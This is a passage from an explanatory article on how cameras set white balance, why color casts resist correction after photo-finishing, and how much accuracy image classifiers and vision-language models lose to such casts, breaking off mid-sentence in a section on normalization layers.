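# Camera white-balance errors and the robustness of image classifiers

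## How does a camera set white balance, and why are its errors hard to undo?

White balance is the step in which a digital camera scales its red, green and blue channels so that white and gray objects look neutral under the light of the scene. A sheet of white paper reflects orange light under a household bulb and bluish light in the shade of a building, but people hardly notice because human vision corrects for much of the light's color. A camera sensor does not make this correction, so the camera has to calculate it. When the camera misjudges the light, or the photographer picks the wrong setting, the whole picture takes on a tint, such as blue or orange, called a color cast.

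Color casts annoy photographers and also cause mistakes in image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "ship" or "cat" to a picture. Most classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labeled photographs. Afifi and Brown, in *Supplementary Materials for What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, show three photographs of cats that a camera rendered with the wrong white balance. ResNet-50, for years a standard network for this task, labeled them a lynx, a doormat and a cup. The network labeled all three as cats after software corrected the colors. The effect of a wrong setting on a picture depends on the order of the camera's processing steps.

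### From raw image to finished picture

A sensor measures how much light falls on each of its pixels. The unprocessed readings form the raw image, and they are linear, so twice the light gives twice the number. The image signal processor (ISP), which consists of camera hardware and software, turns the raw image into a finished one in sRGB, the standard color space of screens and the web. Each manufacturer designs its own ISP, but researchers have pieced together a typical sequence of stages, which *Image Color Correction, Enhancement, and Editing* (Afifi, 2021) describes.

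The ISP first fills in defective pixels from their neighbors, subtracts the small reading that a pixel gives even in the dark, and brightens the corners that the lens leaves too dim. Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so it measures only one of the three colors. The next step, demosaicing, estimates the other two from the surrounding pixels. Many cameras then reduce noise.

The camera applies white balance next, while the values are still linear. It multiplies every red value by one number, every green value by another and every blue value by a third. This is usually called diagonal gain, because the three multipliers form the diagonal of a 3×3 matrix. If the sensor would record a white surface under the light of the scene as (ℓR, ℓG, ℓB), it records a gray surface that reflects a fraction r of the light as (rℓR, rℓG, rℓB). The gains ℓG/ℓR, 1 and ℓG/ℓB turn these readings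 into three equal values, rℓG, which make gray. For example, if the sensor records white as (0.40, 0.80, 0.50), the gains are 2.0, 1 and 1.6. Brooks, Mildenhall and colleagues, in *Unprocessing Images for Learned Raw Denoising*, found similar gains in the records of one set of raw photographs, from 1.9 to 2.4 for red and from 1.5 to 1.9 for blue.

The gains correct colored surfaces only approximately, leaving a small error. Each filter passes a band of wavelengths, and a colored surface reflects some parts of that band more strongly than others, so one multiplier per channel cannot remove the effect of the light exactly.

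After white balance, the ISP converts the picture to a standard color space. It multiplies each pixel by a 3×3 matrix that mixes the channels and gives coordinates in CIE XYZ, a device-independent color space modeled on human vision. Some manufacturers convert directly to sRGB instead.

Up to this point, pixel values keep a fixed relation to the light in the scene. Photo-finishing, the nonlinear color and tone changes a camera applies after white balance, breaks that relation to make the picture more attractive. Lookup tables, which list an output color for each input color, shift hue and saturation and add the manufacturer's look. Another matrix converts the result to sRGB, and the ISP moves any color that sRGB cannot represent to one it can. A tone curve then adjusts brightness, often darkening shadows and brightening highlights to increase contrast.

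The last stage, sRGB encoding, prepares the pixel values for storage in 8 bits per channel. A linear value x between 0 and 1 becomes 12.92x if it is at most 0.00304, and 1.055x^(1/2.4) − 0.055 if it is larger. This is close to the power law x^(1/2.2). The encoding assigns more of the available values to dark tones, which eyes distinguish better than light ones. Virtually no camera applies this encoding alone, so Afifi calls it a misconception to treat the formula as the only nonlinear step between scene and picture, as many software libraries do.

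The whole chain fits on one line, which Afifi, Price and colleagues, in *When Color Constancy Goes Wrong*, write as

I_sRGB = f(T · D · I_raw),

where D holds the three white-balance gains, T is the matrix to the standard color space, and f stands for everything that comes later. D acts first. Any attempt to repair D from the finished picture has to get back through f and T.

### Color temperature and tint

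Photographers describe the color of light by its color temperature, measured in kelvin. The scale is based on a black body, an ideal object that reflects nothing and glows only because it is hot. As a black body gets hotter, its color changes from deep red through orange and yellowish white to bluish white, tracing a curve in a color diagram called the Planckian locus. Color temperature is a position along this curve. An incandescent bulb is near 2850 K and noon daylight is near 6500 K. Daylight and fluorescent tubes are not black bodies, so their color temperature is that of the black body closest in color.

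Many lights lie somewhat off the curve, and a color error in that direction, towards green or magenta, is called tint. Color temperature and tint together determine a white-balance setting, because once overall brightness is set, only two of the three gains can be chosen freely.

The kelvin number on a camera's menu refers to the light the camera is correcting for, so a wrong setting tints the picture the opposite way from what the number might suggest. At 2850 K, the ISP offsets orange light by raising blue, which turns a daylight picture blue. At 7500 K, an orange scene under a bulb becomes even more orange.

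Equal steps in kelvin also produce unequal changes in color. Color changes roughly in proportion to the reciprocal of the temperature, so the usual unit for comparing lights is a million divided by the kelvin value. Going from 2850 to 3850 K is a step of about 91 of these units, but going from 6500 to 7500 K is only about 21. An error of 1000 K is therefore much more serious under a bulb than under a gray sky.

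The right gains also depend on the camera's color filters, so gains that suit 5000 K light on one camera do not suit it on another. Afifi plots the Planckian locus in the raw color spaces of several cameras, and it falls in a different place in each.

### Why auto white balance fails

In auto white balance, the camera estimates the white-balance setting from the image. Zhao, Afifi and Brown (2025), in *Learning Camera-Agnostic White-Balance Preferences*, divide the process into estimating the color of the light and scaling the color channels to cancel it. The scaling is easy, but the estimate is difficult because the sensor records only the product of the light and the surface's reflectance, and infinitely many combinations of the two give the same product.

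To estimate the color of the light, an algorithm has to assume something about the scene. The gray-world method assumes that the scene's colors average out to gray, so it uses the average color of the picture. The white-patch method assumes that the picture contains something white, so it uses the largest value in each channel. A family of methods combines the two by taking the p-th root of the average of the p-th powers of each channel's values, which gives gray-world at p = 1 and approaches white-patch as p grows. Afifi reports that its inventors got their best results at p = 6. Learned estimators replace the fixed assumption with patterns from training photographs in which a color chart showed the true color of the light.

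All of these methods depend on variety in the scene. If a lawn fills most of the frame and its average RGB value, with the light's color already removed, is (0.20, 0.40, 0.20), gray-world attributes the green to the light and doubles red and blue. The grass turns gray, and a white fence at (0.40, 0.40, 0.40) turns a strong magenta at (0.80, 0.40, 0.80). White-patch fails similarly when a room has no white surface and its brightest object is a yellow wall. The camera cancels the yellow, which turns neutral objects blue.

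In *SAFE*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) study scenes of nearly one color, where a white light on a red surface produces the same picture as a red light on a white surface. They find such scenes in close-up portraits, in macro photography, in views of sea, sky or snow, and under stage lights. Their method, designed for this case, lowered the average error by 10% compared with the best earlier method. Most of the error remains, and any method that works from the picture alone must leave some of it.

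Mixed light causes white-balance errors even when the camera estimates each light correctly. A room with a lamp in one corner and a window in the other has two colors of light, and a single set of gains can neutralize only one. If the camera balances for the lamp, the area by the window comes out blue. *CHROMA-MILL* (2026) notes that such scenes are common and that researchers have built datasets and methods that estimate the light pixel by pixel. Nearly all of that work assumes a well-exposed picture, and estimation in very dark scenes is almost unexplored.

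Some departures from neutral are deliberate. Human vision adapts only partly to strongly colored light, so a perfectly neutral picture of a warmly lit room can look unnatural. Zhao and colleagues report that manufacturers often shift white balance away from neutral for this reason, or to keep a recognizable house style. "Correct" white balance can therefore mean either neutral or what the manufacturer intended, and two phones can give the same scene different color casts without either being faulty.

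### Why rescaling the finished picture does not work

White balance is easy to correct in a raw image because, as *Interactive White Balancing for Camera-Rendered Images* (2020) explains, the image has had no photo-finishing. Editing programs such as Adobe Lightroom can apply whatever white balance the user chooses and then imitate the rest of the camera's processing. But most people have only the finished picture, and most collections of training images contain only finished pictures.

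If a camera did nothing after white balance except encode the image with a pure power law, a wrong white balance could be corrected in the finished picture by finding something that should be gray, computing the three channel gains that make it gray, and applying them to every pixel. Suppose the wrong setting multiplies one channel by an unwanted factor g. A pixel that should have the linear value x has gx instead, and encoding with an exponent a turns this into (gx)^a = g^a · x^a. The unwanted factor g^a is the same for every pixel in the channel, so dividing by it corrects bright and dark areas alike. The actual sRGB encoding has an offset and a short linear section, but its formula is public and software can invert it exactly.

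This correction no longer works once a tone curve has been applied. To approximate the unknown curves of real cameras, Brooks and colleagues chose the S-shaped function f(x) = 3x² − 2x³, which resembles the response of photographic film. They apply it after the power law. The example here applies it directly to the linear values, which changes the numbers but causes the same problem. Suppose a gray patch should have the linear values (0.50, 0.50, 0.50), but a white-balance error changes them to (0.60, 0.50, 0.30). The curve maps these to (0.648, 0.500, 0.216), and gains of 0.772, 1 and 2.315 make the patch gray again. The table shows the result of applying the same gains to two other gray patches, one darker and one brighter.

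| Gray patch | Linear values, wrong white balance | After the tone curve | After the three gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.648, 0.500, 0.216 | 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 |
| Half as bright | 0.30, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.216, 0.156, 0.061 | 0.167, 0.156, 0.141 |
| 1.5 times as bright | 0.90, 0.75, 0.45 | 0.972, 0.844, 0.425 | 0.750, 0.844, 0.984 |

The darker patch stays orange. The brighter one turns blue, although the original cast was orange throughout. The reason is that the curve changes the unwanted factor from g into

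f(gx)/f(x) = g² · (3 − 2gx)/(3 − 2x),

and x does not cancel. Red, with g = 1.2, ends up 38% too strong in the dark patch, 30% too strong in the reference patch and 15% too strong in the bright one. No single multiplier can correct all three. Nor is this a quirk of the chosen function: power laws are the only continuous increasing curves for which the factor is the same at every brightness.

The effect in this example also occurs in real photographs. Afifi and colleagues used a photograph of a white bridge and a color chart with a neutral patch, taken with a wrong, bluish white balance. On the 0 to 255 scale, the patch had the values (76, 115, 185) and the bridge (170, 201, 254). Gains that made the patch neutral, at (115, 115, 115), turned the bridge orange, at (255, 201, 158). Gains that made the bridge neutral left the patch blue, at (90, 115, 146). Both were neutral when the camera's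 raw image went through the same stages with the right setting.

They then measured how much error this leaves across 62,535 badly balanced renderings of photographs from several cameras. Each scene contained a color chart, so the three gains came from a surface known to be neutral, and no estimate of the light could do better. The corrected pictures still differed from the properly balanced ones by 4.63° on average. This is the angle between two colors drawn as arrows in red-green-blue space, and it ignores brightness. For scale, the dark and bright patches in the table lie about 4° and 6° from gray. On 2,881 pictures from other cameras, including four phones, the remaining error was 7.99°. Textbooks usually advise undoing a power law of 2.2 before rescaling, but this lowered the two errors only to 4.29° and 7.22°.

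Color matrices do similar damage, but only to colored surfaces. Consider a matrix with the rows (1.6, −0.5, −0.1), (−0.2, 1.4, −0.2) and (0, −0.5, 1.5). Each row adds up to one, so gray stays gray. With the wrong gains from the example above, the gray patch comes out as (0.68, 0.52, 0.20), and three multipliers can bring it, and grays of any other brightness, back to neutral. With correct white balance, a reddish surface enters the matrix as (0.60, 0.30, 0.20) and leaves as (0.79, 0.26, 0.15). With the wrong white balance and the same three multipliers applied afterwards, it ends up at (0.73, 0.24, 0.075), with half the blue it should have. The matrix has already mixed the faulty channels, and scaling cannot separate them.

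If the camera misjudges the color temperature of the light, it may also use the wrong matrix. Zhao and colleagues describe the usual scheme, in which the manufacturer calibrates one matrix for each of two reference lights and the camera blends them according to the reciprocal of the estimated color temperature. With reference lights at 2856 and 6504 K, the correct blend for a scene at 4000 K gives the 2856 K matrix a weight of 49%. If the camera estimates 5500 K instead, that weight falls to 14%.

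Lookup tables add errors that follow no simple formula, because a pixel with a color cast lands on the wrong table entry and the size of the error depends on the color. When the ISP moves colors outside the sRGB range to its edge, several different inputs can produce the same output, and no later calculation can recover which input it was. Many cameras also adjust tone locally, so two pixels with identical raw values can come out differently in different parts of the picture. According to *Spatially Aware Metadata for Raw Reconstruction* (2021), the adjustment may also vary with the type of scene, such as food or portraits.

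Someone who knows exactly how a camera processes its images can reverse much of that processing. Gaining this knowledge takes many photographs of a color chart under controlled light for each camera model, and Afifi observes that such data are rarely available to most users. For pictures of unknown origin, the practical approach is to learn the color change from examples. Afifi and colleagues did this with a polynomial recoloring method that cut the remaining errors to 3.06° and 4.48°.

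### Badly balanced pictures and the training of classifiers

A classifier works best on images that resemble its training examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, as when a network trained on daytime street scenes is run at night. A color cast also causes distribution shift, because it leaves the objects and their labels unchanged but moves the colors away from those common in the training set.

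Color casts are uncommon in large training collections because most of the pictures come from the web, and people choose which photographs to upload. Afifi and Brown (2019) point out in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* that users often discard pictures with strong casts, and Afifi and colleagues likewise observe that badly balanced pictures are rarely uploaded. Neither paper gives a count, but the explanation is plausible. This selection is a problem for classifiers that run on live cameras, such as those in robots or security systems, because nobody deletes the bad frames before the network processes them.

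Augmentation is the most common defense against distribution shift. The developer adds altered copies of the training images, with their labels unchanged, so that the model learns to handle the alteration. Adding mirrored photographs of dogs, for example, teaches a network that a dog facing left is still a dog. To prepare a network for color casts, the developer would add copies with different white balance. These copies have to look like a camera's real mistakes, but as the arithmetic above shows, multiplying the channels of a finished picture does not reproduce the effect of a wrong setting inside the ISP.

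Ordinary augmentation picks its alterations at random. Worst-case training, also called adversarial training, uses the most damaging version of each image within an allowed set. For an image x with the label y, write x_t for the image under setting t, and let the loss L measure how wrong the network's answer is. Training then looks for the network weights θ that minimize the average, over all training images, of

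max over t in T of L(θ; x_t, y),

where T is the allowed set, for instance every color temperature between 2850 and 7500 K. Each round has two parts: a search for the setting that hurts the network most on the image at hand, and an adjustment of the weights to lower the loss at that setting. The choice of T matters a great deal. If it contains only color temperatures, the search never tries a green or magenta tint, and the network gets no practice with one.

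## How much accuracy do image classifiers lose when white balance is wrong?

Networks trained on ordinary web photographs lost about ten percentage points of accuracy in the largest test of wrong white balance, and about six in a smaller test with more realistic pictures. Both figures come from a 2019 paper by Afifi and Brown, which is still the main source on the question. Most later tests change colors in ways that no camera would, and there seems to be no published white-balance test of object recognition in the large models of 2025 and 2026.

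### Emulated errors on ImageNet and ADE20K

ImageNet is the collection of labeled photographs that researchers have used most to compare classifiers. It has 1,000 classes and a validation set of 50,000 pictures that developers keep out of training. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the network's first choice of label is right.

A direct test would need thousands of labeled photographs taken with the wrong white-balance setting, and Afifi and Brown judged that collecting them would be an enormous task. Instead, they altered the existing validation pictures with a white-balance emulator, which recolors a finished picture as if the camera had used another setting. They left out 899 grayscale pictures and made ten versions of each remaining one, at five color temperatures (2850, 3800, 5500, 6500 and 7500 K) and in two photo-finishing styles, for a total of 491,010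 test images.

They then ran six well-known networks from 2012 to 2015 on these images without retraining. Compared with the original images, top-1 accuracy fell by 11.2 points for AlexNet, 11.1 for ResNet-50, 10.9 for ResNet-101, 10.7 for GoogLeNet, 10.4 for VGG-16 and 10.2 for VGG-19.

AlexNet and VGG-19 lost almost the same number of percentage points, but AlexNet was less accurate to begin with. De and Pedersen (2021), in *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, later ran some of the same networks on the same 49,101 color pictures. On unaltered pictures, AlexNet was right 56.7% of the time and VGG-19 72.4%. AlexNet's 11.2-point drop therefore means it lost about one in five of its correct answers, while VGG-19 lost about one in seven.

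Each of these figures is an average over ten versions of every picture, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost at the worst setting. Afifi and Brown note that one of the five color temperatures usually looks close to the correct one. If ResNet-50 lost no accuracy on the two versions at that temperature, it must have lost nearly 14 points on average on the other eight. The versions also differ in photo-finishing, and the paper does not separate its effect from that of white balance. The emulator treats the original picture's white balance as correct, which is likely for web photographs, but nobody checked each picture.

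The same paper includes a test of semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a picture as sky, road, wall and so on. The usual score, intersection over union, is the number of pixels that both the network and the human annotator assign to a class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. If the annotator marks 100 pixels as sky, the network marks 80, and they agree on 70, the score is 70/110, or 0.64. Afifi and Brown made ten versions of each of the 2,000 validation pictures in ADE20K, a collection of scenes with pixel labels. DilatedNet lost 2.3 points of intersection over union and RefineNet lost 3.1. Their pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labeled correctly, fell by 2.4 and 2.6 points respectively.

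Afifi and Brown conclude that segmentation is affected less than classification. They may be right, but scores on ADE20K start much lower, so a small drop can be a large share of the total. SegNet, an older segmentation network that they trained on ADE20K, scored 0.208 on the original pictures and 0.180 on the altered ones, a relative drop of 13%.

### Pictures rendered from raw files

The ImageNet figures depend on the emulator. If it exaggerates a color cast or shifts colors in a way no camera would, it causes part of the measured loss. Afifi and Brown therefore built a second test set from raw files, introducing the white-balance error before photo-finishing, as happens in a camera.

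They collected 518 raw photographs of objects from the CIFAR-10 classes, drawn from three public collections. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, such as airplane, cat, ship and truck. Where a photograph contained several objects, they cropped the relevant ones by hand. They then used Adobe Camera Raw, a program that converts raw files to finished pictures, to render the photographs at different color temperatures and in two photo-finishing styles. This produced 15,098 pictures, about 29 for every raw file. For comparison, they rendered the same photographs with the program's auto white balance and removed by hand any picture with a noticeable color cast.

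The study tested two networks: SmallNet, a small network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and AlexNet, which was pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. It also ran both on the standard CIFAR-10 test images with emulated errors, which allows a comparison of the two methods.

| Network and test pictures | Accuracy, good white balance | Accuracy, varied settings | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
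| SmallNet, CIFAR-10 with emulated errors | 0.799 | 0.655 | 14.4 |
| SmallNet, rendered from raw files | 0.467 | 0.404 | 6.3 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 with emulated errors | 0.933 | 0.797 | 13.6 |
| AlexNet, rendered from raw files | 0.792 | 0.734 | 5.8 |

The emulated errors lowered accuracy by more than twice as many points as the errors rendered from raw files. The emulator may overstate the damage, or networks may have to rely more on color in pictures 32 pixels wide, which show little shape and texture. Both networks also got fewer of the raw photographs right even with good white balance, so they had fewer correct answers to lose. That does not explain the whole gap, because AlexNet lost 15% of its correct answers in the emulated test and only 7% in the raw-file test. The paper does not establish which explanation is right, so the ten-point loss on ImageNet may be somewhat too high.

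The test from raw files gives the better evidence that wrong white balance does harm, but the size of the loss is uncertain. This is partly because the 15,098 pictures come from only 518 photographs, and renderings of the same photograph are not independent tests. If each photograph is counted once, an accuracy of 0.79 has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The difference in accuracy is less uncertain than that because the same photographs appear on both sides of the comparison, but the six-point loss is still a rough estimate.

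CIFAR-10 is also an easy task, with ten classes as different as frogs and trucks. Color probably matters more when a network has to tell similar things apart. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes in pictures of the same size, emulated errors reduced AlexNet's accuracy from 0.768 to 0.526. That is a loss of 24.2 points, compared with 13.6 on CIFAR-10. The loss from real errors could therefore be well above six points on a task with many similar classes.

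Removing the badly balanced pictures by hand gives a clean baseline for comparing right and wrong settings, but it also removes the only auto white-balance failures in the test. The remaining errors all come from applying fixed color temperatures to every scene, whatever its light. A photographer might get a sunlit lawn at 2850 K by forgetting to change a setting, but an auto white-balance system would rarely be so far off. Auto white balance can also produce a green or magenta tint, which this test does not cover. The six-point loss is the drop in accuracy when the setting is wrong. Estimating the loss for a camera in daily use would also require knowing how often its white balance is wrong and by how much.

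A single desktop program rendered every picture. Afifi and Brown say its results are virtually identical to a camera's own, and it certainly comes closer than any recoloring of a finished picture. But it probably does not reproduce the local tone adjustments that many phones make, so the test results may not apply to phone pictures.

### Other changes of color, and newer networks

Two later studies altered the colors of ImageNet pictures far more crudely. They did not measure the effect of white-balance errors, but they tested more networks, and De and Pedersen included some that were new in 2021.

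De and Pedersen's main distortion was to set one or two of the red, green and blue channels of the finished picture to zero. Setting blue to zero gives a yellow cast, and setting red to zero gives a cyan one. Zeroing a channel amounts to a diagonal gain with a multiplier of zero, which no camera would apply. They also converted the pictures to gray. The next table compares their results with the white-balance losses that Afifi and Brown measured. EfficientNet is a family of networks first published in 2019, and the original series runs from B0, the smallest model, to B7, the largest. All losses are in percentage points.

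| Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures (%) | Loss, emulated white-balance errors | Loss, blue set to zero | Loss, red set to zero | Loss, all color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7 | 11.2 | 33.4 | 43.9 | 24.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 17.2 | 10.9 |
| VGG-19 | 72.4 | 10.2 | 16.2 | 24.9 | 15.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.8 | not tested | 8.1 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.8 | not tested | 2.9 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

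The two teams may have used slightly different copies of the older networks, so small differences between their results mean little. Even so, emulated white-balance errors reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy about as much as removing all color. Every network in the table lost more accuracy when red was missing than when blue was. If the same holds for milder casts, pictures that are too blue would reduce accuracy more than pictures that are too orange, but Afifi and Brown's averages are not enough to confirm this.

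The loss in accuracy varies most between generations of networks. With the blue channel removed, AlexNet lost 33.4 points and EfficientNet-B7 lost 2.9. De and Pedersen found that accuracy on the distorted pictures generally rose with network size, both among EfficientNets and in another recent family. With only the blue channel left, however, even EfficientNet-B7 fell to 61.6%, and AlexNet fell below 1%. A network that loses three to five points when a whole channel is removed would probably lose less than ten to a wrong color temperature, but nobody appears to have tested this.

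Hu and Shi (2022), in *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, added a semi-transparent color overlay to each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures, using 27 colors in turn. A wrong white-balance gain multiplies pixel values, so black stays black, whereas an overlay also tints the shadows and lowers the contrast. The gray overlay helps separate the effect of lower contrast from that of color, because it fades the picture without coloring it. It lowered the accuracy of DenseNet, a network from 2017, by only 1.4 points, from 82.1% to 80.8%. An orange overlay lowered it by 10.8 points and a pure green one by 19.5, so most of the loss under those two overlays came from color.

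Hu and Shi's exact figures may be unreliable. AlexNet scored 71.6% on their unaltered pictures, compared with 56.7% in De and Pedersen's test, which suggests that many of Hu and Shi's pictures came from the networks' training set. Their ResNet-50 results are also inconsistent. Accuracy starts at 85.8% in two tables but falls to 71.2% under the orange overlay in one and 55.3% in the other.

### Large models and current benchmarks

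Many systems now recognize objects with a vision-language model, which takes a picture and text as input and answers in text. Several recent benchmarks test these models on pictures with altered colors, but mostly by changing hue. A hue shift rotates every color by the same angle around the color wheel, so red might become green and green become blue, while gray stays gray because it has no hue. A white-balance error instead tints gray surfaces and pushes all colors towards the same side of the wheel. A model could therefore be robust to one of these changes but not the other.

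*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of distortion to the images in two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMBench and MMMU-Pro. Its main results cover nine vision-language models with publicly available weights. On MMBench, whose questions depend heavily on the image, removing all color lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on average, and so did swapping the color channels. On MMMU-Pro, where the models rely more on reasoning and general knowledge, removing color lowered accuracy by 0.4 points and swapping the channels had no effect on average. Rotating the hue by as much as 90 degrees was never among the five most harmful distortions for any model. Distortions of shape and detail lowered accuracy far more, by up to 34 points. These results suggest that current models depend less on color than the networks of 2012 to 2015 did. But choosing among a few answers is easier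 than choosing among 1,000 labels, and none of the 49 distortions is a white-balance error.

*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 vision-language models on questions whose answers do not depend on color. Each of 493 pictures had nine recolored versions, made by rotating the hue of the whole picture or of one region by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A model received credit for a picture only if it answered correctly on the original and all nine versions. LLaVA-OV-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, received credit for 38.7% of the pictures, and InternVL2.5-26B, which has 26 billion, for 83.0%. These scores do not measure the accuracy lost to recoloring, because a model that fails on the original picture receives no credit, just like one that fails only on a recolored version.

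*Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (Yue, Xiao and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether models notice a white-balance error, but not whether the error makes them misidentify objects. Eight models were shown pairs of synthetic color charts, one neutral and one with a color cast. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the neutral chart in all 24 pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 named the color of the cast correctly every time but picked the neutral chart in only 16 pairs. When estimating the color temperature of the light, these three models were off by 715 to 1,056 K on average, and the five models with public weights by 1,358 to 2,133 K. One of the five, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, answered 5500 K for every picture. A model that can recognize a cast might allow for it when naming an object, but the study did not test this.

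*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. Many vision-language models use CLIP or a similar network to process images. The tests include a distortion called color shift, which resembles a white-balance error because it changes the overall color balance of a picture. However, the scores for different versions of CLIP are averages over many distortions, so they do not show how much accuracy is lost to color shift alone. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) gives some reason to expect large models to be sensitive to camera settings. It reports that such networks encode how a picture was taken and processed, including details that people can barely see. These traces can help or harm recognition, depending on whether they tend to occur with particular labels.

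Standard robustness tests have the same gap. ImageNet-C (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) became the usual benchmark for distorted pictures. Its 15 main distortions cover noise, blur, weather and digital damage such as compression, but not wrong white balance. De and Pedersen cited the lack of color distortions in existing benchmarks as a main reason for their study. *RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models on difficult scenes that a robot might meet, but its lighting category covers only pictures that are wholly or partly too bright or too dark.

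Even the benchmarks made with real cameras leave out white balance. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, for which researchers displayed ImageNet pictures on a screen and photographed them with the room light on and off, varying the sensor's sensitivity, the shutter speed and the aperture. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) extended the idea to 192,000 photographs of objects under more kinds of light, varying the same three settings. Adding white balance to such a test looks feasible, since researchers photographed each test scene at several white-balance settings, including auto, for *Improving the color accuracy of lighting estimation models* (2025). They used the pictures to test software that estimates a scene's lighting, not a classifier.

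## Why does a color cast change what a network predicts?

A color cast can make a network misclassify a picture because many of the network's features, the patterns its layers respond to, depend on color as well as shape. If the training pictures rarely show the same kind of object under differently colored light, training does little to make those features independent of the light's color. People can usually still recognize the objects, and the cast leaves their shapes almost unchanged.

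### Too little variety of light in training

The most obvious possible explanation is that training collections contain few images with color casts. Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2020) call ImageNet's photographs "presumably white-balanced" in *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*. Researchers can test this explanation with computer-generated pictures, because they control the lighting.

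In *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior* (2021), Lengyel, Garg and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on renderings of objects under a 6500 K light, with ten classes and 1,000 images per class. They then tested it on renderings under black-body lights from 1900 to 20,000 K. Accuracy fell quickly as the light moved away from 6500 K. The renderings had no white balance, so the test resembles using a camera with its white balance fixed at 6500 K.

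If lack of variety causes the failure, adding variety should reduce it. Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues tested this in *Planckian Jitter* (2022) using self-supervised learning, in which a network learns without labels to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. For one network, they tinted the copies with the colors of black-body lights between 3000 and 15,000 K. For the other, they used standard color jitter, which randomly changes hue, saturation, brightness and contrast and turns some copies gray. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's features, using untinted pictures of birds or of fruit and vegetables.

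The network trained on black-body tints kept nearly the same accuracy from 4,000 to 14,000 K, while the one trained with color jitter lost accuracy as the light moved away from white. However, the tints came from multiplying the color channels of finished pictures, which does not reproduce a camera's white-balance error, and the same kind of tint was used in training and testing.

### Features that respond to absolute color

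A network's first layer computes weighted sums of the red, green and blue values in small patches of the image. Suppose one feature has weights of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so it measures how far red exceeds the average of green and blue. A gray surface at (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) gives 0, and a reddish one at (0.60, 0.40, 0.40) gives 0.20. An orange cast that changes the gray surface to (0.60, 0.50, 0.30) also raises its result to 0.20. Later layers cannot use this feature alone to distinguish a gray surface under the cast from a reddish surface without it.

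Comparisons between neighboring patches are more stable. If a cast multiplies red by 1.2 everywhere, the ratio of red in two patches does not change. Lengyel and colleagues put an edge detector in front of the network, which passes on local changes and discards the color of uniform areas. Networks with this layer kept their accuracy better as the light changed, which suggests that absolute color is part of the problem. The best of the five detectors they tried cancels the brightness of the light but not its color, and it did better than one designed to cancel both. The benefit may therefore come mainly from discarding color information, not from correcting for the light.

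*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) found a similar pattern in robot control and also measured how much performance was lost by ignoring color. The study trained SmolVLA, a model that turns camera pictures and a written instruction into arm movements. The table gives its success rates on one set of simulated tasks, with and without augmentation that could rotate hue by any angle and varied saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness.

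| Training | Ordinary light | Grayscale pictures | Randomly chosen colored spotlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 81.2% | 0.0% | 15.4% |
| Broad color augmentation | 79.4% | 80.1% | 77.4% |

The augmented model performed as well without color as with it, and colored light barely reduced its performance. Spotlights also change brightness and cast shadows, so color may not explain the whole difference. On a real robot instructed to pick up either a red or a blue ball, the augmented model succeeded in 48.8% of trials under ordinary light, compared with 78.8% for the model without augmentation.

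A model can cope with colored light without ignoring color. When the researchers kept the other augmentations but left hue unchanged, the robot succeeded in 95.0% of trials under ordinary light and 88.8% under a colored spotlight. The model trained without augmentation succeeded in 21.3% of trials under the spotlight, even though the cameras' auto white balance was on.

Zini and colleagues looked for color-sensitive neurons by comparing each neuron's response to its preferred image patches in color and in grayscale. They found far fewer in networks trained with color jitter than in those trained with black-body tints. The effect on accuracy depended on picture size. On flower pictures 32 pixels wide, the network trained with black-body tints was right 42.8% of the time and the one trained with color jitter 30.0%. On pictures 224 pixels wide, with networks trained on ImageNet, color jitter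 was slightly ahead, at 93.2% compared with 90.3%. They suggest that shape and texture are enough to classify the larger pictures. This fits the idea that emulated casts did so much damage on CIFAR-10 partly because its pictures are tiny.

### Attention that moves to another part of the scene

A color cast may also change a prediction by shifting the network's attention, meaning the parts of the picture to which it responds most strongly. Afifi and Brown rendered one photograph at two color temperatures. ResNet-50 labeled one version "bee" and the other "rapeseed", a crop with yellow flowers, and its attention differed considerably between the two. In their supplementary example, AlexNet labeled a picture "corn" at one color temperature and "packet" at another.

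If the bee is sitting on a rapeseed flower, as the labels suggest, both answers name something in the picture, and the cast changed which scored higher. ResNet-50 scores each label by averaging its features over the whole picture and taking a weighted sum, so each part of the picture adds to or subtracts from the score. A cast changes these contributions unevenly because the petals and the insect have different colors. When the flower's contribution to "rapeseed" grows or the insect's contribution to "bee" shrinks, the network's attention and its label can change together.

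In this network, then, a shift of attention probably reflects the changed features rather than acting as a separate cause. Two examples are also too few to show how often attention shifts when a cast changes the predicted label, or when the label stays the same.

### Why normalization layers may not remove a cast

Many networks contain normalization layers, which shift and scale features into a standard range. Since wrong white balance also scales channels, these layers might seem able to cancel it. Batch normalization, the type used in ResNet, replaces a feature value a with

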